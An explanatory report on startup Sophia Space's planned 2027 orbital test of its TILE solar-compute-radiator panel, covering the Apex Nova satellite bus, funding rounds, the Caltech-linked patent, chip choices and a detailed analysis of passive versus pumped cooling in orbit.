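# Sophia Space's planned 2027 test of orbital data center technology

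## What did Sophia Space announce in June 2026?

Sophia Space is a startup in Pasadena, California, that designs computers to run in Earth orbit. Its main product, the TILE (Thermal Integrated LEO Edge), is a flat module with solar cells on one face, processors inside, and a radiator on the other face that sheds the processors' heat into space. On June 23 Sophia Space (2026) announced that it had chosen Apex, an American satellite manufacturer, to supply the spacecraft for a 2027 demonstration mission. The spacecraft, Apex's Nova model, will carry TILE hardware. The mission will be the first orbital flight of a TILE, according to Via Satellite's *Sophia Space Raises $7M, Selects Apex Space Bus for Orbital Compute Demo*.

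Executives from both companies talked mostly about what might follow the mission. Rob DeMillo, Sophia's chief executive, talked about satellites that make their own decisions for defense, commercial space and Earth observation. Leon Alkalai, the founder and chief technology officer, said the company was building a "backbone" for future space infrastructure. Ian Cinnamon, who runs Apex, said the mission was the kind of work that suits Nova. DeMillo also told Via Satellite that unnamed customers will run tests on the system in orbit.

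Sophia Space did not name a rocket, orbit, price or launch month. Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $10M for Build Orbital Data Center Tech* reported that in February the company expected the first complete TILE to fly in late 2027 or early 2028, so in June the company settled on the earlier end of that range.

### The satellite that will carry it

Engineers divide a satellite into a payload, which does the job the customer wants, and a bus, which does everything else. According to NASA, a bus usually generates and stores power, controls temperature, points and propels the spacecraft, navigates, communicates, and handles commands and data. Apex sells buses from a catalogue, with a set of options. A buyer such as Sophia Space can then concentrate on the payload, though it still has to fit the payload to the bus and test the two together.

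Nova is the middle of Apex's three sizes. Apex's *Nova* product page lists a payload of up to 300 kg, an average of 1 kilowatt of power for it, and circular orbits between 500 and 1,100 km up. These are low Earth orbits, which extend up to about 2,000 km. Most proposals for computing in space use low Earth orbits because they cost less to reach than higher orbits and allow faster communication with the ground, according to *Data Centers in Space* (2026), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and advises for the US Congress.

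A TILE makes its own electricity, and the company designed it to take none from its host. If that holds on the demonstration flight, the module will depend on Nova more for communications and pointing than for power. Pointing is important because the panel has to keep one face to the Sun and the other to dark space.

No Nova had flown when Sophia Space made its announcement. The first launched in July 2026 and is in orbit, according to Apex's mission page, *Crossing the Threshold*. Apex paid for the flight itself to test the platform before selling it widely. The flight lowers one risk for Sophia Space. If a new module fails on an untested bus, engineers may struggle to tell whether the module or the bus is at fault. By 2027 Apex should have some months of experience with Nova in orbit, which should make a fault in the TILE easier to recognize.

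### Edge computing first, data centers later

People use "orbital computing" to mean two different things. Edge computing in orbit means processing data on or near the satellite that collects it. An Earth observation satellite might run a trained AI model on its pictures and send down only those that show a wildfire, or only the fire's coordinates. An orbital data center is a large computing facility in orbit, or a group of linked satellites that serves as one. It could do work that data centers on Earth do now, such as running cloud services or training AI models.

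A single small computer in orbit can be useful for processing data collected there, since there is often no other way to handle all of it. An orbital data center is useful only at scale, and it would have to compete with data centers on the ground for much of its work. GAO judges that small facilities for processing data from space may be closer to maturity than large ones for training AI. The large ones would need bigger solar arrays than anyone had launched and assembled in space as of April 2026, and cooling systems that nobody has proven at that size.

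The 2027 flight will test edge computing. The TILE will process data from onboard sensors, and engineers will see how well it runs AI models for image processing and other tasks, according to Payload's *Sophia Space Raises $7M, Taps Apex for 2027 Demo Flight* (2026). In July, Alkalai described the hardware to GeekWire as one tile with four GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI work. The company's design for a full data center has about 2,500 tiles, as Aerospace America reported from a talk DeMillo gave in January. Even if the flight goes perfectly, engineers could learn little about how thousands of tiles would unfold, divide up work and stay cool side by side.

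The trade press nonetheless emphasized data centers. Reim's report for Aviation Week was headlined *Sophia Space To Test Orbital Data Center Tech On Apex Sat*, while Sophia Space's June announcement discussed edge computing throughout and mentioned data centers only in the standard company description at the end. Both descriptions have some basis, because the company presents the flight as a step from edge computing to data centers. DeMillo told Via Satellite that Sophia Space plans to deploy orbital data centers by 2030 and is taking a "crawl, walk, run" approach, in which it builds a business on edge computers and then uses the same technology in data centers.

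That order has a commercial reason. DeMillo told GeekWire in February that selling edge computers brings in income and makes the company known while it refines the hardware, and that the customers pay for the launches. A software trial comes before any of this. Sophia Space began it in November on Kepler Communications satellites and had released no performance results, according to EconoTimes' *Sophia Space Begins In-Orbit Trial of Software on Kepler Satellites* (2026).

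In the timetable that Alkalai gave GeekWire in July, sales of TILE systems start in 2028, four to six satellites test the whole system in 2029 and 2030, and larger numbers follow in the 2030s. By 2030, then, only a small trial constellation would be in orbit, and "data centers" is a generous term for that. Alkalai said in February that he did not see Sophia Space as a rival to data centers on Earth for the next 10 or 20 years.

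### Why anyone wants computers in orbit

For a data center, the main attraction of orbit is electricity. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so it stays in nearly constant sunlight, with no clouds or air in the way. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that a solar panel there yields roughly three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on Earth. Power on the ground is also getting harder to find. GAO reports that the US Department of Energy expects data centers to account for up to 12 percent of the country's electricity demand by 2028, and Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, describes technology leaders pitching orbit as a way around both strained grids and opposition from neighbors. For edge computing, the attraction is the data. DeMillo told Payload that satellites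 discard most of what their sensors collect because they lack onboard processing and bandwidth to Earth. Heat is a problem for both uses. Practically all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which moving air or water carries away on Earth. Space is cold but nearly empty, so a satellite can get rid of heat only by radiating it as infrared light, and more heat requires more radiating surface.

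The optional radio that Apex offers for Nova illustrates the bandwidth problem. It sends 350 megabits per second, so one terabyte takes more than six hours to send, and a satellite in low orbit usually passes over any one ground station in about ten minutes. An operator can add stations or faster links, but a sensor that collects terabytes a day will soon produce more data than they can handle.

Sophia Space's case for its design depends on how it handles heat. Large spacecraft often pump fluid to carry heat from the electronics to separate radiators. DeMillo argues that a TILE does not need pumps, because each module spreads its own heat and radiates it from its back. That would save weight and leave more power for computing. The argument is plausible for a thin panel with a modest amount of heat to lose. Whether it holds beyond that depends on temperatures and areas, and the company's slogan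 of working with physics instead of fighting it does not include those figures.

### From beaming power to sending data

The idea grew out of the Space Solar Power Project at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), which set out to collect sunlight in orbit, turn it into electricity and beam the power to Earth as radio waves. In 2011 the property developer Donald Bren approached Caltech's president about a research project, which he and his wife Brigitte agreed to fund. Their support will eventually exceed $100 million, according to Caltech. The project needed very light structures that could fold up for launch and open out in space, with solar cells and electronics built into them. In 2023 its test spacecraft became the first to transmit power wirelessly in space.

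The math showed that selling that power would work, "but the economics didn't quite work out," DeMillo told Payload. Beaming energy down means converting sunlight to electricity, electricity to radio waves, and radio waves back to electricity at a receiving station, with losses at every stage. Alkalai suggested putting a computer on the panel and using the electricity there. The satellite would then send down data, which takes far less power to transmit.

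Alkalai had spent 32 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech manages. The data center design came from an internal JPL program for risky ideas outside the laboratory's regular missions, according to a July 2026 company announcement carried in Pipeline's *New Patent for Space-Based Data Centers*. The design built on earlier work from the solar project, and at least one of the patent's seven inventors, Caltech professor Sergio Pellegrino, helped lead that project. Alkalai said cooling was the key technical problem. He told GeekWire that the "eureka moment" came when the group compared the sunlight that the front of a tile absorbs with the power that the chips need and the heat that the back gives off, and found that they balanced.

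Alkalai left JPL in 2021 to work in startups and founded Sophia Space in June 2023 within Mandala Space Ventures, a Pasadena firm that creates and backs space companies. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and he says that within a year the data center industry was asking for vastly more energy and Sophia Space's "reason to exist just skyrocketed."

Sophia Space and Caltech, which jointly own the patent, applied for it in October 2024 and received it on July 14, 2026, three weeks after the company announced the flight. The patent is evidence that an examiner found the design new, but not that a tile will stay cool in orbit, which the flight is meant to test. The other six inventors know the design, but Alkalai also says they all hold shares in the company, so their endorsements are not independent.

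DeMillo, the chief executive, also once worked at JPL and at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center. He has since worked in startups, and seven of the nine companies in his record were sold or went public, according to Aerospace America. GeekWire names a third co-founder, chief growth officer Brian Monnin, who worked at Intel and Microsoft before starting two companies in Seattle.

### The money raised by June 2026

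Sophia Space has financed this work with fairly little equity. In May 2025 it raised $3.5 million in a round led by the Seattle investor Unlock Ventures. In February 2026 it raised another $10 million from a group led by Alpha Funds, KDDI Green Partners Fund and Unlock. On the day of the Apex announcement, Sophia Space (2026) said it was completing a further $7 million raise from investors including SparkLabs Group and EverGreen, a network of former employees of the chipmaker Nvidia.

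Sophia Space raised the $7 million through SAFE notes (simple agreements for future equity). Investors pay now and receive shares later, usually when the company next sells stock at an agreed price. This lets a young company raise money without first settling what it is worth. Sophia Space intends to spend the money on product development, engineers and sales staff, and, according to Payload, a production line for TILEs.

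The three rounds add up to $20.5 million. Sophia Space and Payload both give the total as $22 million, and neither explains the $1.5 million difference. Either amount may cover ground tests and a demonstration flight, but neither will pay for a constellation. Sophia Space has turned to leasing to fund that, and in September Sophia Space (2026) announced a $300 million financing framework for ten satellites.

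## How is one of the computer tiles built?

A TILE is a square panel one meter on a side and one centimeter thick. *Space-Based Data Centers* (2025), the patent application behind it, gives the fullest account of its interior, layer by layer. Sophia Space has changed some parts since the filing, including the processors, but has kept the basic arrangement. In June 2026 Reim still described the product as a sandwich of solar panels, computing modules and a passive cooling system.

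### The layers, from the sunny side to the dark side

Solar cells cover the face that points at the Sun. They power everything beneath them and reach about 100°C or more. The next few layers keep that heat away from the processors.

A sheet of Kapton, a heat-resistant plastic film, lies directly under the cells. It can be as little as 7 microns thick, about a tenth of the width of a human hair. Flexible supports hold a second sheet a short distance below the first, and the space between them is the thermal break. The application also calls this space an "air gap," although in orbit it contains no air. The vacuum insulates well because heat can cross the gap only as infrared light or through the supports. Designers could also put insulation there.

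The circuit board sits below the second sheet and carries the processors, memory and power converters. The design in the application preferably uses a flexible board, a thin polymer film with conductors printed on it, because it can roll or fold for launch. The components sit side by side instead of in stacks, which keeps the tile thin and gives each chip its own patch of radiator.

A processor is much smaller than that patch, so on its own it would heat only the metal right behind it. The heat spreader touches every component that gives off much heat and carries the heat sideways, which evens out the temperature. One suggested material is thermal pyrolytic graphite, a form of carbon that conducts heat along its flat layers several times better than copper does. Another option is heat pipes, which are sealed tubes in which a liquid boils at the hot end, condenses at the cold end and flows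 back without a pump. The application also allows for microfluidics, tiny channels of liquid that usually need a pump, so it is broader than the pump-free product that Sophia Space plans to sell.

The last layer is the radiator, a sheet of aluminum that faces dark space and gives off the heat as infrared light. In some versions, the outer surface of the heat spreader is the radiator. The product appears to keep the two layers separate, since DeMillo described to Payload a "heat spreader that's pushed up against an aluminum alloy radiator."

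If a tile folds, its spreader and radiator have to bend or come in segments. This matters mainly for large arrays, because a single panel one meter across can go into a rocket flat.

### Following the power

*Space-Based Data Centers* includes a worked example of a tile's power budget. The solar cells supply 259 W, split among four quarters called quads, so each quad gets about 64 W. Converters, assumed to be 80 percent efficient, change this power to the voltages that chips need, leaving 51 W for the processors in each quad. The example uses Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100, a chip for running trained AI models. A card with this chip takes 25 W, so each quad can run two.

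Each card covers 51 square centimeters and the solar cells that feed it cover 817, so the processor takes up about 6 percent of the area beneath its cells. The rest is free for memory, other parts and cooling. Sunlight provides fairly little power per unit of area, so a chip powered by the cells directly above it needs a lot of space, which also serves as its radiator.

The example also implies a size for the tile. If 817 square centimeters of cells produce 25 W, producing 259 W would take about 0.85 square meters, nearly all of a one-square-meter panel. That agrees with the dimensions of one meter by one meter by one centimeter given in SpaceNews' *Sophia Space claims $10 million in seed round* and in a caption credited to the company in AIAA's *Space-based Data Centers Patent Obtained by Sophia Space, Caltech* (2026). Cosmic Log's *Sophia Space raises $10M for orbital computing systems*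 (2026) describes the tiles more loosely as "tabletop-sized."

One centimeter leaves little room for the electronics. Nvidia's larger developer kit for the chosen processor is about 7 cm tall with its carrier board and cooler. Sophia Space will have to remove both and use the heat spreader for cooling instead.

The product may generate more power than the application's example. DeMillo described an array of about 2,500 tiles to Payload as a 1-megawatt system, which works out to 400 W per tile. A square meter in orbit receives about 1,360 W of sunlight, so the cells would have to convert 29 percent of it across the whole panel, compared with 20 to 25 percent in the application's example. The best spacecraft cells can reach 29 percent, but they are expensive.

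The example's 80 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with DeMillo's claim that a TILE uses 92 percent of its power for computing. Either the product's converters are much more efficient or he doesn't count conversion losses.

### Compute quads and support quads

In one layout in the application, three of the four quads are compute quads, with processors and memory. The fourth, a support quad, holds a battery, power electronics and the network switches that connect the processors to one another and to the rest of the array. Ordinary data centers have similar switches at the top of each server rack. A tile with this layout would run six of the Qualcomm cards, drawing 150 W in all.

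The battery powers the tile when Earth blocks the Sun. Several versions of the design have 100 watt-hours of storage. If each tile has that much, it could run six cards for at most 40 minutes. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit can spend about 35 minutes of each orbit in shadow, so the battery would just about cover that time. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the tile would seldom need the battery. The solar cells also have to power some heating because batteries and memory work well only within a certain temperature range, as DeMillo explained in the January talk reported in Aerospace America's *No Fans Needed*.

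Elsewhere the application uses the same three-to-one split for whole tiles, with three compute tiles for every support tile. If one tile holds the battery for its neighbors, power cables have to run between them. Alkalai has ruled that out for the product. He told GeekWire that optical fibers connect the tiles: "Only data is shared. No power, no thermal, no copper wires." Any tile that has to keep working in shadow therefore needs its own battery.

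There are good reasons for keeping the tiles separate. Copper cables that carry a lot of power across a large array are heavy and waste some of it as heat. Glass fiber is light and cannot pass a short circuit from one tile to the next. Alkalai also argues that the usual approach, bringing all the power and cooling into the satellite's central body, works up to a certain wattage and then becomes "almost impossible." He has not given that wattage, so his argument is hard to check.

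The drawback is that a tile whose solar cells fail will lose power even if its neighbors have some to spare, and a busy tile cannot send its heat to an idle one. Only computing jobs can move between tiles. Sophia Space is writing the Sophia Orbital Operating System (SOOS) to move them. According to Aerospace America, SOOS will monitor the temperature and workload of each tile and shift jobs elsewhere if a quad or a whole tile fails.

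Sophia Space applies the same rule to the satellite that carries a tile, so no power passes between the two. Payload reported that a customer could attach a tile to a satellite on an arm, or fly it alongside as a separate small satellite with a laser link.

### Four small Nvidia computers

In 2025 Sophia Space offered its tiles with a choice of Qualcomm or Nvidia chips, according to Datatechvibe's *Orbital Data Centres Near-Future Reality as Sophia Space Raises Funding*. It has since settled on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, with four in each tile. DeMillo confirmed the choice of chip in March, when Nvidia (2026) announced a line of products for space. A Jetson Orin is a computer about the size of a playing card or smaller, which engineers build into robots and cameras. It is much smaller than SpaceNews' description of a tile's contents as "four enterprise servers" suggests.

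Jetson Orin is a family of modules that range from 7 to 75 W and from 34 to 275 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), according to Nvidia's specifications. Sophia Space names the family but not the module it will use. The most powerful, the AGX Orin 64GB, reaches 275 TOPS and draws between 15 and 60 W, depending on how the user sets it. The mid-range Orin NX draws at most 40 W. With one module in each quad, the application's budget of 51 W would run an NX at full power or an AGX slightly below it. That would leave no quad for support, so the battery and switches would have to fit around the processors and share their power.

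Four AGX Orins would give a tile a peak of 1,100 TOPS. The six Qualcomm cards in the application, at up to 200 TOPS each, would have given 1,200 for less electricity. WikiChip's *Cloud AI 100* reproduces Qualcomm's own similar figures of about 197 TOPS at just under 20 W for the chip alone. So speed does not explain the switch to Nvidia. One likely reason is that an Orin is a complete computer with its own general-purpose processor and memory, while the Qualcomm chip needs another processor to direct it. Another is probably software, since many AI developers already write for Nvidia's chips and could move a program to a tile with few changes.

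These are small machines next to the GPUs in a data center. The closest comparison is Nvidia's B200, because Nvidia rates its speed in 8-bit integer arithmetic, as it does for the Orin. Nvidia rates a server with eight B200s at 72,000 TOPS, or 9,000 each, and Exxact's *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments* lists the power of one B200 as 1,000 W. Nvidia rates its newer Rubin at 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but in floating-point arithmetic, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts its power at roughly 1,800 W.

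| | One AGX Orin 64GB | A TILE with four | One B200 | One Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum power | 60 W | 240 W | 1,000 W | about 1,800 W |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 275 trillion | 1,100 trillion | 9,000 trillion | 17,500 trillion |
| Memory | 64 GB | 256 GB | about 180 GB | 288 GB |

About eight tiles would match one B200, and about sixteen would match one Rubin. Nvidia sells Rubins in racks of 72, so one rack would match more than 1,100 tiles, close to half of the 2,500 in Sophia Space's design for a full data center. The gap with Rubin is probably wider than this, because the B200 and Orin figures assume that the chip can skip some of the zeros in a model, which doubles the score, and the Rubin figure does not.

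The gap is much narrower per watt. An AGX Orin at full power delivers about 4.6 TOPS per watt, compared with 9 for a B200, so a tile gets about half as much computing from the same amount of electricity.

Memory speed also limits what a tile can do. A chip has to read much of a language model's stored data to produce each word, and an AGX Orin reads about 205 gigabytes a second, compared with 19,200 for a Rubin. Four Orins also cannot pool their memory as easily as GPUs in a rack can. A tile should be able to run small language models and programs that pick out ships or smoke in a picture, but it cannot run the largest models.

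Sophia Space's home page, *Orbital compute and data centers*, also lists tiles with "Jetson + Blackwell." Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200. A B200 would need almost four times as much power as the whole tile described in the application, so the company presumably means a smaller Blackwell chip, such as Nvidia's Thor.

### What the patent covers

Sophia Space and Caltech received US patent 12,679,564 in July, with the same title as the application. According to the company's announcement in Pipeline, it covers designs for large, modular data centers in space. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, describes it as a patent on a space-based data center with "orbital server modules," the separate spacecraft that make up the data center.

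The emphasis on data centers carries over to the patent's claims, the numbered statements at the end that legally define what others may not copy. The first and broadest claim in *Space-Based Data Centers* covers a group of spacecraft. Each must be able to communicate with the others, adapt when the number of spacecraft changes, and carry a flat array of layered tiles, some for computing and some for support. Every component in the array must draw power from nearby solar cells and shed its heat through the radiator beneath it. The graphite spreader, the thermal break and the flexible circuit boards appear only in narrower claims that build on the first.

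Read literally, the first claim would not stop a competitor from flying one tile on one satellite, which is what Sophia Space plans to do in 2027. But these are the claims as filed, and the granted wording may differ because patent examiners often make applicants narrow their claims.

The application reports no tests, and its 259 W is an assumption about what the solar panels can provide.

The patent goes back to a provisional application from 2023, according to Sterne Kessler's *When the Cloud Leaves Earth*, so a rival of Sophia Space trying to show that the design was not new would generally need to find a description from before then. The US government has certain rights in the invention because NASA funded the work at JPL. In such cases the government can usually use the invention without paying royalties.

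Alkalai told GeekWire that he would like to license the design to other companies. He also said that the data centers planned by SpaceX and by Starcloud, a startup in Redmond, Washington, do not appear to use passive cooling and so would not infringe the patent. If he is right, the patent gives Sophia Space little leverage over either company unless that company adopts a design similar to the tile.

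## Can a flat panel keep its chips cool without pumps?

In theory, a one-square-meter panel can cool a few small processors without pumps. Its solar cells turn at best a little over a quarter of the sunlight that falls on it into electricity, which the chips then turn into heat. The radiator is as large as the solar array, so it can shed that heat at near room temperature. The harder part is spreading the heat from a few small chips across the whole panel while keeping out the heat of the solar cells.

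### The heat balance of one tile

Every warm surface gives off infrared light, in an amount given by the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

heat shed per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and the result is in watts. Emissivity measures how well the surface radiates heat compared with a perfect emitter, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the heat radiated depends on the fourth power of temperature, a surface at 77°C sheds almost twice as much heat as one at 27°C.

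Emissivity depends mostly on the finish. White paint can reach about 0.9, while bare polished aluminum is around 0.1 or below. The patent application, *Space-Based Data Centers*, suggests aluminum cladding for the radiator. At an emissivity of 0.1, a square meter of bare aluminum would have to reach nearly 190°C to radiate the 259 W in the application's power budget, so Sophia Space will need to coat the cladding. The figures below assume a coating with an emissivity of 0.92.

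The panel's temperature settles where the heat going out equals the heat coming in. If 259 W leaves through the back and nothing else warms it, T⁴ is 259 divided by (0.92 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸), which gives 265 K, or about -8°C. Absorbing another 34 W of infrared light from Earth raises the back to about 1°C. A tile with the best solar cells might produce 370 W, and its back would settle at about 17°C without the infrared light from Earth.

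These temperatures depend on the thermal break, the insulating gap behind the solar cells. Without it, both faces would share all the heat. A panel that absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight takes in about 1,225 W, all of which becomes heat, including the portion that first powers the chips. Radiating from both faces, the panel would settle near 56°C. The chips would be hotter than that, because their heat has to flow into the panel. Many chips could survive this, but with much less margin.

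With a perfect thermal break, the back has to radiate only the heat from the electricity the chips use. The front radiates the other 966 W and settles near 96°C, which agrees with the application's figure of about 100°C or more for the solar cells.

Infrared light crosses a vacuum gap, so the gap alone does not insulate this well. The infrared could carry a few hundred watts per square meter between two bare plastic sheets at these temperatures. At least one of the facing surfaces needs a shiny metal coating, which reflects infrared and emits little of it.

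Each square meter of panel collects its own sunlight and radiates its own heat, so the heat balance is the same for any number of tiles. A tile in the middle of an array of 2,500 should be no hotter than a tile flying alone. This is the strongest point in favor of the design, but it also means that a small tile cannot be powerful. In July GeekWire described the tiles as 4 inches square with four processors each. A panel that size would catch about 14 W of sunlight and make perhaps 4 W of electricity, too little to run even one Jetson Orin.

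### An independent calculation

Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), three researchers at the University of Austin, analyze the same kind of panel in more detail in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*. They propose a satellite of about 16,000 panels, each with solar cells in front, a radiator behind and chips in between. They cite Sophia Space's tile as support for their approach, but neither group had flown a panel, so their agreement is not evidence that the design works.

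The first estimate assumes nearly ideal conditions, with an emissivity of 0.92, perfect insulation between the faces, and gallium arsenide solar cells, which are very efficient and expensive. Far from Earth, the front would settle at 84°C and the back at 17°C. In orbit, the back would be at 20°C at 2,000 km, 22°C at 1,000 km, and 24°C at 600 km, where the front would be at 88°C. The back is warmer at lower altitudes because Earth fills more of the sky and adds more heat, 14 W per square meter at 2,000 km and 34 W at 600 km.

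That allowance for Earth looks low. In a dawn-dusk orbit, a panel facing the Sun stands edge-on to Earth. By the standard geometric formula, each square meter of its back at 600 km receives about a quarter of the infrared that a square meter of Earth emits. Earth emits about 240 W per square meter on average, so the back would absorb about 55 W. That would put the 259 W tile at about 5°C instead of 1°C, which is still cool.

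Gallium arsenide cells are probably too expensive for a satellite this size, so Gaalema and colleagues base their main design on a cheaper cell made of thin silicon and perovskite. To keep the cell near 70°C, they let 80 W per square meter leak through the insulation to the back, which warms the radiator to about 35°C and the chips to about 41°C. These temperatures are a better guide to a practical panel than the ideal figures, and most computers on Earth run hotter than these chips would.

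They spread the heat with a vapor chamber, which is in effect a heat pipe flattened into a sheet. It is 2 mm thick and holds a little water at low pressure, and a mesh wick draws the water back to the chips. They roughly estimate that the chamber could carry 1 kW from a 20 by 7 cm module across a panel 1.7 m on a side with a temperature drop of only about 5°C.

Cool chips should also use less electricity. Transistors leak current even when off, and they leak more when hot. A designer who knows a chip will stay cool can choose transistors that switch at a lower voltage, and the energy used each time a transistor switches falls with the square of the voltage.

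Gaalema and colleagues estimated how temperature would affect the energy Nvidia's Rubin chip uses to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. At about 41°C, it would use 0.204 joules per token. With ordinary liquid cooling, at 85 to 90°C, it would use 0.213 joules, only 4 percent more. On a satellite with a hot radiator, the chip would be near 105°C and use 0.274 joules, about a third more than at 41°C. It would also run about a fifth slower.

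All of this is calculation. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated the chip figures from one published operating point and write that the other values must be confirmed by experiment. They list a three-dimensional simulation of the panel's cooling as future work. Sophia Space would also get less of the benefit, because it buys finished Jetson modules and cannot choose the transistors inside.

### What the ideal balance leaves out

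A more complete equation comes from Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, an analysis by a physicist at JPL, where Alkalai used to work:

heat to shed = area × (emissivity × view factor × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ − heat absorbed from outside)

The view factor is the share of the radiator's output that reaches space without hitting another part of the spacecraft. Turyshev uses values between 0.7 and 0.9. The radiator also absorbs outside heat from direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by Earth, Earth's infrared, and the rest of the satellite. If this absorbed heat equals 20 percent of what the radiator emits, the radiator has to be 25 percent larger. At 40 percent, it has to be 67 percent larger.

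A tile cannot grow to make up the difference, so it gets hotter. The back of a 259 W tile would settle at about 34°C if the tile received 55 W from Earth, leaked 80 W through its thermal break and had 15 percent of its view blocked by the satellite that carries it. DeMillo's description of a 1-megawatt array implies a tile that produces 400 W, and its back would settle at 58°C under the same assumptions. That leaves much less margin than the 259 W tile has, which is plenty.

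The equation treats the radiator as having a single temperature, but a real panel is hotter near its processors. Sophia Space has not published the thickness of its heat spreader. If it is 1 mm thick and each of four processors gives off 60 W through a patch about 6 cm across, a graphite spreader would leave that patch about 11°C hotter than the edges of the processor's quarter of the panel. With aluminum alone, the difference would be 70 or 80°C, so a good spreader is as important to the design as the radiator.

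Using four small processors instead of one large one also helps keep the chips cool. If a single module gave off 1 kW, as in the Austin design, 1 mm of graphite would leave it more than 100°C hotter than the panel's edges, which is why that design needs a vapor chamber.

The joints add a few more degrees. Two metal plates pressed together touch at only a few points, and in a vacuum no air carries heat across the gaps between them. Engineers usually fill these gaps with a soft conductive material, which must survive launch vibration and years of warming and cooling.

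Insulation keeps the chips cool but makes the solar cells hotter, which lowers their efficiency. An ordinary solar array stays much cooler because it radiates from both faces. Gaalema and colleagues expect gallium arsenide cells to be about 31 percent efficient in an ordinary array and 27 percent efficient at 87°C. At 27 percent, a square meter makes about 367 W, so DeMillo's figure of 400 W per tile looks out of reach unless he was rounding up. The patent application gives a lower figure of roughly 280 W per square meter, based on a module 60 m on a side that produces about 1 megawatt.

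In a dawn-dusk orbit, the back of the panel faces Earth's night side and receives little reflected sunlight. In an orbit that crosses the middle of the day side, the satellite passes between Earth and the Sun, so the back of a Sun-facing panel faces the sunlit Earth. At 600 km, the back could then absorb around 250 W, about as much as the chips give off. If it absorbed that much continuously, the 259 W tile would warm to about 41°C. The actual peak should be lower, because this heating would last only part of each orbit and the tile would take perhaps half an hour to respond. Sophia Space has not said which orbit the 2027 flight will use.

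Small pointing errors do little harm. A panel tilted 20 degrees from the Sun loses 6 percent of its sunlight, and the chips have slightly less heat to shed. Direct sunlight reaches the back only if the panel turns more than 90 degrees from the Sun, which could happen if the satellite lost control and tumbled. Even a fresh white coating on the back would then absorb more than 250 W at the worst angle.

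A tile can also get too cold. A 10 kg tile that started at 1°C and had no source of heat could cool to about -45°C during 35 minutes in Earth's shadow. If the battery keeps the processors running, their heat will keep the tile warmer.

A dawn-dusk orbit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it at the altitudes Nova can reach. Turyshev's eclipse formula gives up to about 20 minutes of shadow per orbit at 600 km around one solstice. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an altitude of 1,600 km to avoid shadow altogether.

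Batteries are the part most sensitive to cold, since charging a lithium-ion cell below freezing can damage it. A panel back near 1°C even in full sunlight is only just above freezing, which may be why DeMillo's power budget includes heating for the batteries and memory.

An idle tile has a similar problem. Its chips give off little heat, so the back cools, while the solar cells get hotter because they convert less of the sunlight into electricity. Sophia Space plans to manage this partly in software. DeMillo told GeekWire that SOOS will handle "process heat management across the tiles," which means moving jobs between tiles, since the tiles cannot exchange heat. An operator might have to run jobs on some tiles just to keep them warm.

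### Pumped loops

Most large satellites move heat to their radiators through heat pipes, without pumps. The International Space Station pumps liquid instead, and so would many of the proposed orbital data centers, which group their processors and connect them to a separate radiator. Such a radiator can have two useful faces and run hotter than a tile. Raising its temperature from 77°C to 112°C cuts the area it needs by almost a third, because of the fourth-power law. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator, so their maximum temperature limits how hot it can run. Turyshev notes that a radiator at 77°C is already close to that limit once the temperature drops across the chip's package, the cold plate and the liquid loop are included.

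Gaalema and colleagues compared their panel with three pumped designs. The last column is speculative because it assumes a cooling system with a much smaller temperature drop between chip and radiator than current systems have.

| | Flat panel | Pumped, cool radiator | Pumped, warm radiator | Pumped, hot radiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiator | 35°C | 45°C | 60°C | 80°C |
| Chips | 41°C | 90°C | 105°C | 105°C |
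| Solar cells | 66°C | 27°C | 27°C | 27°C |
| Radiator area, compared with the solar array | 100% | 41% | 34% | 27% |
| Energy per token | 0.204 J | 0.213 J | 0.274 J | 0.274 J |

The flat panel has the coolest chips but needs by far the largest radiator. The pumped design with the cool radiator does about 6 percent more computing per square meter of solar array than the flat panel, because its solar cells stay cool and produce more electricity. Subtracting the power used by the pumps, which this comparison leaves out, would narrow the gap slightly.

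The flat panel may weigh less than a pumped design despite being larger. In the Austin design, the radiator weighs about 2.4 kg per square meter and also holds up the solar cells, so the array needs no frame of its own. Turyshev assumes between 2 and 10 kg per square meter for a separate radiator, including its supports and protection against punctures. A pumped radiator with 41 percent of the area would weigh more than the panel's radiator at the heavy end of that range, but much less at the light end.

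Pumps need little electricity. In Turyshev's equation, a pump's power is proportional to the flow of liquid and the pressure needed to drive it. In a 1-megawatt satellite where the cooling water warms by 10°C and loses one atmosphere of pressure around the loop, a pump that is 50 percent efficient would draw about 5 kW, or 0.5 percent of the satellite's power. Long, narrow pipes could raise that several times over, and so could a smaller temperature rise, which needs a faster flow.

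Reliability is the better argument against pumps. A pump can wear out or seize where nobody can replace it, and a piece of debris that punctures a pipe can drain the whole loop. The expected number of punctures rises in proportion to the radiator's area and its time in orbit, so Turyshev concludes that megawatt satellites need radiators divided into sections that operators can isolate. That adds valves, sensors and weight. A tile with a graphite spreader has no liquid to lose, and although a vapor chamber contains liquid, a hole in one disables only one panel.

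A pumped radiator is not always smaller than a passive panel. Bargatin and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania designed a 2 kW computer with a pumped water loop. Its radiator measures about 2 by 3 m and weighs about 5 kg, with the electronics at about 80°C. It handles about 333 W per square meter, which is within the range of a tile. The loop's main advantage is that the processors can sit together in one box, where they exchange data easily and the cooling water also shields them from radiation.

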